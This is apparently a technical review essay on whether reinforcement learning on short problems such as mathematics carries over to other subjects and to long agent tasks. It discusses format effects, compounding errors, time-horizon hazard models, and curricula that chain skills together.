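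The order fits the results, but three numbers are too few to establish much. The measure also gives the same distance from mathematics to medicine as from medicine to mathematics, so it can't explain why training transferred in one direction and not the other. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser reasoning includes the stricter kind, which would explain the direction, but they don't test this.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, argues instead that mathematics, code and science transfer well because pre-training covers them heavily, while sparsely covered areas such as abstract logic benefit little. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), however, RL on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles. It also often reduced coding performance, in contrast to the results of both Huan and colleagues and *Breaking Barriers*. The difficulty of the training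 problems may partly explain the disagreement, since *From Pixels to Digital Agents* warns that training only on very hard ones, such as AIME questions, can sharply lower accuracy on simpler tasks, including basic programming.

On-policy training can explain only part of these results. *Breaking Barriers* used the same kind of on-policy RL as Huan and colleagues, and its mathematics model still lost 1.8 points outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues' model lost far more, 27 points on IFEval, after supervised fine-tuning, so RL may well do less damage, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But avoiding damage doesn't produce a gain in medicine or law. The starting model also matters. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that model gained 1.4 points on the other subjects.

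### Subject or format

Different starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Huan and colleagues started all their RL training from models that had only been pre-trained, and such models often can't answer in the form a test expects. Hu and colleagues mostly started from models that could already follow basic instructions, so there was less to gain from learning that form.

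*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 updates of RL on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on GPQA-Diamond from 7.0% to 35.5%. GPQA-Diamond is a four-option test, so guessing earns 25%, and the model started well below that. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam covering many subjects, rose from 17.0% to 57.6%. Training on competition mathematics can't have taught the model biology or history. It must have known much of the material already and learned to reason towards an answer and then state it clearly. That change is useful, but it is little evidence of whether mathematical skill helps with other subjects.

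Format can also make a model look as if it has forgotten things. Huan and colleagues tested the released version of Qwen3-14B in two modes, and it scored 70.7% on HaluEval when it answered directly and 5.5% when it reasoned at length first. The weights were the same in both modes, so the model had not lost the knowledge. Some of the "forgetting" after supervised fine-tuning, including the 2.3% on HaluEval, is probably the same effect. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found a similar effect after RL on code. A model fresh from pre-training picked up the rigid layout of coding answers, which made its answers to other questions harder for the scoring program to extract.

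Acting through a web page is a much bigger change of format. *Portable Reasoning*, an Amazon article about training web agents, describes a test of this change that keeps the subject the same. Amazon's researchers put questions from standard benchmarks on web pages, where the model had to read the question, click on a box, type its answer and submit it. The model did well on grade-school mathematics in plain text, but its performance collapsed on the web page. It tended to describe the input box and write that it would type something, instead of working through the problem.

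The researchers then applied RL to mathematics problems in this web-page form, rewarding the model only for submitting a correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand questions, most of the gap had closed. The model also improved on web-page versions of MMLU questions about history, law, medicine and other subjects. The training contained only mathematics, so the model can't have learned those subjects from it. This suggests that the obstacle was the format, and that brief training in one subject removed it for others.

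Amazon gives no scores and doesn't name the model. The mathematics and MMLU pages also had much the same layout, so the model may have learned only to use that layout. A comparison with RL on text-only mathematics, or on pages that required clicking but no reasoning, would show whether the model learned to reason while acting or just to operate the page. Amazon does report that agents with this training did better on real web tasks. In one, the agent had to count the reviews that contained a certain word. An agent without the training scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error, while the trained one searched for the information when it wasn't visible.

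Published figures for a simpler tool show the same pattern. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, gave models a Python interpreter, which lets a model write a short program and see the result. They then used RL on mathematics problems only. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Benchmark (scores in %) | No tool | Tool, before RL | Tool, after RL |
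|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 51.9 | 18.0 | 86.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 |
| TheoremQA, applying theorems | 41.4 | 35.2 | 50.3 |
| WebInstruct, many subjects | 60.4 | 52.3 | 73.6 |

Before RL, giving the model an interpreter lowered its scores on every test in the table, even though using it was optional. After RL on mathematics, the model scored higher on every test with the interpreter than it had without it before training. The WebInstruct questions included physics, business, philosophy and biology, and the model's use of the interpreter changed in the same way on these questions as it did in mathematics. Again there is no comparison with text-only RL, so some of the gain may have come from practice at reasoning rather than at using the interpreter.

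*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a proper test because it varies the format of training while keeping the subject the same. Some models learned mathematics by RL with reference text supplied, while others had to look things up in a book. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering questions by searching, the models trained with supplied text did worse than the starting model. Learning to look things up carried over beyond mathematics, though unevenly. On CL-bench, which tests how well a model uses information in its prompt, the models trained this way gained 4.5 points over the starting model in reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 points in applying systems of rules.

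For the vending business, these findings suggest that a model may reason well about prices in a chat window but badly when it has to enter them in a stock system. They also suggest that, at least for short tasks, the problem is fairly easy to fix, and that the practice tasks don't have to be about vending machines.

Format probably doesn't account for all transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned to produce checkable counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by RL. The models improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks, although they had not trained on examples from those benchmarks or practiced their answer formats. The improvement came with the RL stage. It seems to be a transfer of skill, though only within mathematics.

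### Small models and larger ones

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used a model size of 1.5 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues' language models had 3 billion, Yuan and colleagues' had 4 billion, and Huan and colleagues' had 14 billion. The largest models in the two surveys had 32 billion, and many of the surveyed models were a year or more old by 2026.

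It isn't clear whether larger models transfer more or less. Hu and colleagues argue that larger models overfit more to the subjects they are trained on. In one pair of models in their survey, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 4.0 points outside its training subject, while the 14-billion version lost 5.7. In another family, the 7-billion version lost 23 points and the 14-billion version gained 24. Swings that large suggest problems with answer formats more than a general effect of size. Chen, Yang and colleagues found slightly more transfer in their larger model. Compared with the same models without the tool, the average gain on their three tests outside pure mathematics was 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 10.2 at 32 billion.

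Results on much larger models are harder to interpret, because frontier laboratories train on many subjects at once and can't attribute a gain in law or medicine to training on mathematics. Mehta and colleagues ran a simple RL recipe on a far larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, but they trained it on coding with tools rather than on mathematics.

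## How errors add up over a long task

A model that can place one stock order correctly still has to place hundreds of them in a year, along with thousands of other small decisions. The simplest way to estimate the effect of length is to assume that the model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

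n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step (p) | Steps completed half the time (n) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

When errors are rare, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer. This favors the general-skills view, because if RL on short problems makes each step more reliable, longer tasks should come within reach without long training episodes. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the model can complete, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that progress on short benchmarks can seem to stall while the tasks that models can finish keep getting longer.

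The formula implies that a model making ten decisions a day needs an error rate of about one in 5,300 to have a 50% chance of a year without mistakes. A real shop survives most of its mistakes, so it doesn't need a faultless year. If a model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effect is the same as cutting its error rate tenfold. The habits of checking and backtracking that RL strengthened in the Countdown experiments would therefore help more on long tasks than on short ones.

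### Following a plan that someone else made

The formula also assumes that p stays constant throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by having a model keep a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

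The team first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a steady 99% accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though each turn's score ignored earlier mistakes in the total. Larger models lasted longer, although they had no more information than the small ones.

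To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every past answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so a long prompt lowers their accuracy by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such drop. But adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern, so after a transcript full of wrong sums it is likely to produce another.

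By contrast, Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one. One possible explanation is that RL rewards a model for being right and so weakens its tendency to continue a pattern of errors. That would be a clear case of short-task training fixing a long-task problem. However, these models also worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning or referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier history helped the non-reasoning models too, so RL may explain only part of the difference.

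Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not get past six, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Among 2025 frontier models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, which by the formula is roughly one mistake in 9,800 steps.

Keeping a running total is an unusual task because a single error ruins the result and the model never has to choose what to do. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including one that involves shopping on a simulated website.

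### The half-life model

Most work does not divide into equal, countable steps. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), replaced steps with minutes of human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however much it has already done. If h is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is:

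S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. He judged that the model fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

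The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models METR tested, while the half-life model's constant hazard implies about three times.

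The prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Some of this gap may come from how the horizons are measured. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, though resampling the tasks would probably change the measured 80% figure too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that both horizons come from one fitted curve. Because the curve has only two parameters, better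 results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the estimated 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. Still, noise would not consistently make the ratio too low from one model to the next.

### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the hazard change during a task:

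S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The risk per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. With k at 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, much closer to 27 minutes than the half-life model's estimate. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, which would have explained the rest of the gap, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents, and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled by this".

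A falling hazard would be encouraging for long tasks. An agent that had kept the vending business going until March would probably keep it going until December. Hamilton took his result to mean that models get better as a task proceeds.

But the same curve can appear even if an agent's hazard stays constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, perhaps because it is weak at cybersecurity. Overall, its 50% horizon would be about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. Its success would fall below 80% early because it fails quickly on the hard tasks, then stay near 50% for hours because it continues to succeed on most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. A similar mix might also explain the human results. People's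 success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, compared with the 6% expected under a constant hazard. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may have mixed stronger and weaker workers.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the type METR fits can always come from such a mixture if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, so no amount of such data can show that the hazard falls within tasks.

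Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same risk per minute, because both require two hours without a failure. This also holds for a mixture of tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding once at the two-hour task is more likely, because its second hour is safer than a fresh start. If the hazard rises, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely.

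Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model whose 95% confidence interval pointed to a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in the older release, including Opus 4.5, comparisons between runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard was weaker in the newer release, and none of its ten frontier models showed one when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

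Reading these results as a description of what happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, the results may mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Either way, if k is above 1, extra reliability increases the length of tasks an agent can complete by less than the simple formula suggests. A tenfold cut in the hazard increases that length by a factor of 10^(1/k). At Zhao's median estimate for the frontier models in the newer release, k is about 1.9 and the factor is about 3.3.

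### Reasoning past the training limit

Besides making errors along the way, a model may stop too soon. RL on mathematics limits the length of a solution, and a solution that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Cache* that this teaches a model to finish within the limit. If the model continues past the limit at test time, it has to reason from a longer text than any it was trained on, and it tends to ramble and repeat itself. Raising the limit helps, but longer solutions take more compute to generate and make RL harder to run well.

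Wu and colleagues changed the procedure for producing an answer instead. The model reasons for up to about 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most 2,048 tokens, and discards the original reasoning. It then starts again with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but each round is no longer than the model's usual solutions. A model can often improve on a summary of a failed attempt more easily than it can solve the problem from nothing, and the method relies on this. In the later rounds, the model most often checked the results in the summary and sometimes tried a different approach.

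The procedure works to some extent without any training, and RL can improve it. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on each problem, picked two of the resulting summaries, and generated eight attempts from each, rewarding correct answers with GRPO. They also stored old summaries and used them as starting points, so the model could practise the later rounds of a long chain without producing the earlier ones again. The training problems were all mathematics. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

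| Training and procedure (scores in %) | HMMT, competition mathematics | IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | FrontierScience, olympiad science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, single pass | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary RL, single pass | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| No further training, with summaries | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary RL, with summaries | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| RL on reasoning from summaries, with summaries | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

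With 512,000 tokens, the last model reached nearly 70% on HMMT. The gains extended to problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. When both models used summaries and had 16 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20% of these and the trained model nearly 35%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary RL doesn't by itself teach a model to make good use of extra rounds, but their results are more favorable to ordinary RL than that. On science questions, it seems to have brought no improvement in a single pass. With summaries, though, the same model scored 4 points higher than the untrained one and almost matched the specially trained one, so short-task RL had apparently taught it something useful that didn't show in a single pass. On HMMT and FrontierScience, more than half of the total improvement came from the procedure and needed no training.

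The reward is the main difficulty in applying this method to a business. In mathematics, every round can end in an answer that a program checks, so Wu and colleagues don't have to work out which round deserves the credit. They acknowledge that rewarding each round for its own answer discourages a model from using an early round for exploration that helps only later. The method assumes that each round brings the solution nearer, but a shop owner may have to accept a bad month to learn what customers want.

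### From four steps to sixteen

*Reasoning Cache* keeps each stage of a long task similar to the short tasks the model has practised. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows, with simple tasks, why that might matter. Each task was a chain of operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step the model saw the tables produced so far and two possible operations, and it had to choose the right one and write its tool call. A wrong call only used up one of a limited number of tries.

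The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the correct actions for four-step chains. The model then completed all 20 test chains of four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps, and none of 20 with sixteen. Independent errors at a constant rate can't account for this. If they gave the model a 25% chance of completing eight steps, it would have only a 50% chance of completing four, and the chance of completing all 20 four-step chains would be about one in a million. Accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the failures either, because the model still did poorly when the researchers put it back on the correct path before every step of the sixteen-step chains. After the fourth step, it chose the right action only 50.4% of the time, about as well as guessing between the two options.

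The prompt had changed, because it contained more and more tables as the chain went on. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except the ones needed for the next step, the same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step chains with no further training. This wasn't a fair test of the model's ability, because hiding the other tables also showed it which table mattered. But naming the relevant table while leaving all of them visible raised the number of completed chains to only 7 of 20.

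Training at the full length also worked. A second copy of the model, trained on the same number of actions from sixteen-step chains, completed 17 of 20. This favours the long-run-training view, although training on longer chains built from short problems might supply the same experience more efficiently. But length alone wasn't enough. In each of three training runs, models trained on sixteen-step chains with the irrelevant tables hidden completed all 50 test chains when those tables were hidden and none when every table was visible.

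This was supervised training of a small model, which imitated correct actions and never had to discover them, so it is weak evidence about RL or frontier models. A newer model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step chains with all the tables visible and no training on these tasks. It made at least one rejected call in every chain but recovered in the 16 it completed.

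## Whether skills learned separately combine into longer tasks

The experiment with table operations compared training on short chains with training on long ones, but a more basic comparison is between training on chains and training on single steps. A model might practise ordering stock, setting prices and paying refunds as separate exercises, then fail when it has to do all three in the same week and the refunds use up the cash for the next order. The general-skills view depends on separate skills combining without much extra help. Several teams have tested this with RL on small puzzles, where it is clear what the separate skills are and how many each task needs.

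### Single operations and chains of operations

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data structures, the standard ways in which programs organize information. In a binary search tree, for example, smaller values go to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. Inserting 5, 2 and 8 into an empty tree puts 5 at the top, 2 on the left and 8 on the right. Deleting 2 and inserting 3 then leaves 3 on the left. Each operation is easy, but it acts on the tree that the previous one produced, so an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

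The researchers ran RL on two copies of the same model. One was trained on single operations, such as inserting one value into a given tree, and the other on chains of operations. Both runs used GRPO for 30 training steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts at each, and rewarded only a correct final answer. A problem's length is the size of its data structure and, for a chain, also the number of operations. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

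The tests covered three kinds of long task:

- **One skill repeated.** The model makes a series of insertions.
- **Skills alternating.** Insertions and deletions come in random order, so the model has to switch between them.
- **Branches that merge.** The model builds a segment tree, which means splitting a list of numbers in half again and again, summarizing each piece, and merging the summaries. It works on each half separately and has to retrieve both results later.

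The chains used five data structures: arrays, binary search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters. Most experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the team repeated the test with alternating skills on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Training on single operations barely helped models with chains of operations. It made them better at single insertions but only marginally better at repeated insertion, and it brought little or no gain in any of the three model families when insertions and deletions alternated. On the merging task, accuracy quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew. Training on chains improved performance on all three kinds of chain and left the models about as good at single operations as copies trained only on single operations.

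The two runs had the same number of training steps, but the chain-trained model carried out several times as many operations because each training chain contained several. This extra practice can't explain the merging results, because every model was already close to perfect at the single operations involved. But that near-perfect accuracy also means that most groups of attempts were probably all correct, so single-operation training can hardly have changed the model. The merging test therefore comes close to comparing training with no training. Even so, it shows that a model can learn all it can from RL on short tasks and still fail at the long task made from them.

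Even the chain-trained models did much worse on longer problems, with the steepest decline on the merging task. He et al. attribute the decline to the need to coordinate results from separate branches, but the amount of work may also explain part of it. A segment tree over 30 numbers has 59 nodes, and building it takes 147 applications of the basic skills, compared with 30 in the longest chains. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that merging isn't always the hard part. In the number game Countdown, models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d), which merge two separate results, before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

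### Why single steps cover so little of a chain

He and colleagues explain the gap partly by compounding errors, as in the pⁿ formula. They add that a chain takes the model into situations that single exercises rarely contain. If ε is the model's error rate on single-operation practice, they prove that

chance of failing the chain ≤ C × ε

Each situation has a ratio, which is the expected number of times it comes up in a chain, given no earlier mistakes, divided by its share of the practice examples. The coverage factor, C, is the largest of these ratios. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only if practice contains the same mix of situations as the chain.

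Suppose a model gets 99% of single operations right and is then given a chain of ten. If errors are equally likely in every situation, it fails about 10% of chains. Suppose instead that all its errors occur on trees that have just lost an entry, and that such trees make up 5% of the practice examples but half the steps in a chain. The model still scores 99% on the practice examples, but it is wrong on 20% of those trees, and each chain includes five of them, so it fails 67% of chains. C is 5/0.05, or 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

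He and colleagues also give an extreme case in which a model has to insert the numbers 1 to T into a list in order and gets every insertion right except the last. Its error rate on single insertions is only 1/T, yet it fails the chain every time. So only perfect single-step accuracy can guarantee success on chains of every length. On merging tasks, even that isn't enough, because sometimes two branches are ready at once and the model has to choose which to work on, a choice that single-operation exercises never include.

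Transfer from chains to single operations is easier than the reverse because the first step of a chain is a single operation. If a mistake on that step always ruins the chain, a model that fails 10% of chains gets at most 10% of first steps wrong. This limit applies only to operations that resemble the first step, but it doesn't weaken as the chain gets longer.

The mathematics sets an upper limit on failure, so it shows how a chain can go wrong despite good single steps, but not that these models failed for that reason. In the most relevant measurement, single-operation training helped no more on chains with many switches between inserting and deleting than on chains with few. The idea does apply easily to the vending business. A pricing exercise would probably describe a tidy stockroom, but six months into the year the model may have unsold drinks, an unpaid invoice and a supplier it has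 already argued with.

A small test with software tools showed the same pattern. He et al. trained one model on 300 requests that needed a single function call and another on 300 that needed several. The single-call model did poorly on requests that needed several calls, while the other did well on both types. However, a typical multi-call request asks for the weather in several cities, and none of those calls depends on the result of another. The single-call model may have done poorly only because it learned a format of one call per answer, not because it couldn't combine skills.

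### RL on pairs

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but made little progress on problems that needed both. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues suspected that such training gave models no incentive to combine skills, and tested how much practice at combining them a model needs.

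The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't have learned about them in pre-training. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "tihess" gives "sehit". The model first learned each function by supervised training on its own correct solutions. The researchers then hid the definitions and ran RL on either single functions or pairs. The tests used combinations of functions that the RL stage had left out.

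After RL on single functions, the model scored about 90% on single functions, but below 25% on pairs of functions and near zero on three or more. After RL on pairs, it scored 64% on new pairs, about 30% on three functions and 15% on four. After supervised training on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it scored only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. He et al. likewise found that models given supervised training on worked chains did well at the trained lengths, but got worse faster than RL-trained models on longer chains.

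RL on pairs also changed the type of mistake the model made. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. Afterwards, none did, and the most common failure was an error within a single function. The trained model's lead on five-function problems grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, so combining functions was a new ability by the pass@k standard. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in ordinary mathematics, where the base model caught up with more attempts.

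Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability to combine skills carried over to Countdown, which none of the models had practised with RL. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%. A model with the same RL on strings but no basic Countdown training failed completely. The ability therefore carried over only when the model already had the basic skills for Countdown, and even then accuracy with four numbers was only about 6%.

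### Longer chains from primary-school problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built longer tasks by chaining problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which gives $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her parents and grandparents give her $15 and $30, so she needs another $5. James writes a letter with that number of pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to say how many pages he writes in a year. The reward depends only on this final answer, which is 1,040.

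The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared this curriculum with three other runs that used the same amount of computation.

| Training (accuracy in %) | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
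| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains that lengthen in stages | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that solving chained problems requires additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The model may also have been unfamiliar with problems containing blanks that refer to earlier answers. Either way, more training on single problems hardly improved its performance on chained ones.

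The run with a random mix of lengths is hard to interpret. It included chains of two, but the model ended up far worse at them than it was before training, so something probably went wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, an even mixture of single functions and pairs worked well. A model needs some practice at combining skills, but these results don't show that the practice has to come in stages.

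The gains extended to harder tests. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half problems out of 30 to about three, while ordinary RL on GSM8K reached 6.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary RL. The ordinary run may have had much less training in these comparisons, because every stage of the curriculum added 200 steps. The largest improvement was in propositional logic, where the curriculum raised accuracy from 22.9% to 47.1% and ordinary RL lowered it to 12.4%.

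### How a curriculum changes the cost of learning

Motwani and colleagues also analyse why lengthening chains gradually should take fewer attempts than starting with long ones. Let qⱼ be the chance that the model gets step j right when every earlier step was right. The chance that it completes a chain of H steps is

s = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

If the only reward comes at the end, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts in a batch. If every q starts at 0.5 and the chain has 20 steps, s is about one in a million, and the model needs batches of around a million attempts to learn much. Each extra step doubles the batch size needed.

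A curriculum adds a step only when the model has mastered the previous one, meaning that its chance of an error there has fallen to some small ε. To complete 20 steps half the time, the model needs an ε of about 3.5%. It then reaches the step it is currently learning at least half the time, so successes are common. Towards the end of each stage, failures at that step become rare but are the most informative attempts, so the batch must be large enough to include some. The required batch size is proportional to 1/ε, which is about 29 here and grows only in proportion to the number of steps, H. In this theoretical model, it grows at the same rate when every correct step is rewarded.

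The proof assumes that each step depends partly on its own separate set of weights and that learning a new step doesn't damage old ones. It also assumes that the model masters each chain length before moving to a longer one, but in the experiment the model still failed more than 40% of two-problem chains at the end of training. The proof shows what an ideal curriculum could achieve, but the experiment stopped at five-problem chains, where accuracy was under 10%.

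### Larger models and harder problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to competition-style mathematics, using models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. In one example, the model has to find X, the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. Y, which is 6 less than X, then replaces a number in a second problem, and only the answer to that second problem counts.

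Models trained with RL on linked pairs of problems had higher average accuracy across six benchmarks than models trained with ordinary RL on the original problems. The gain was 3.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 3.7 for the 8-billion, 4.3 for the 14-billion and 10.5 for the 30-billion. The 30-billion model's gain was so large partly because ordinary RL had worked badly on it, leaving it well behind the 14-billion model. Gains were larger on chains of three problems, even though training never went beyond pairs. Accuracy on these chains rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for the 4-billion model and from 70.1% to 80.4% for the 14-billion model.

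To test whether the link between the problems mattered, Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on pairs of unconnected problems placed one after the other. It averaged 24.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after ordinary RL and 30.3% after training on an equal number of linked pairs. When the prompt supplied the first problem's answer, the average was 28.0%. So the benefit came from having to work out a result and then use it, not from reading longer prompts.

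One of their findings supports the general-skills view. Ordinary RL on unlinked mathematics problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on linked pairs. If solving a pair only meant solving two equally difficult problems independently, a 2.3-point gain on single problems would raise accuracy on pairs by at most about 4.6 points. Training on single problems may have helped here, when it did so little elsewhere, because the starting model had already learned to write long mathematical solutions. He and colleagues deliberately avoided models with heavy training in reasoning. The large laboratories' current models have had a lot of this training, so the gap He and colleagues measured may be smaller in them.

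### How much combining is enough

*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its model could solve each arithmetic sub-problem, but RL on chains of three to five of them helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while *Select and Improve* started with longer chains, where perhaps no attempt succeeded.

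*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. With direct RL, accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

Overall, the experiments favour the intermediate view, though the longer practice tasks can be built entirely from short problems. Pairs are often enough to start with if the model occasionally succeeds at them, and a few worked examples can help when it doesn't. But RL on separate skills alone usually left longer tasks almost as hard as before.

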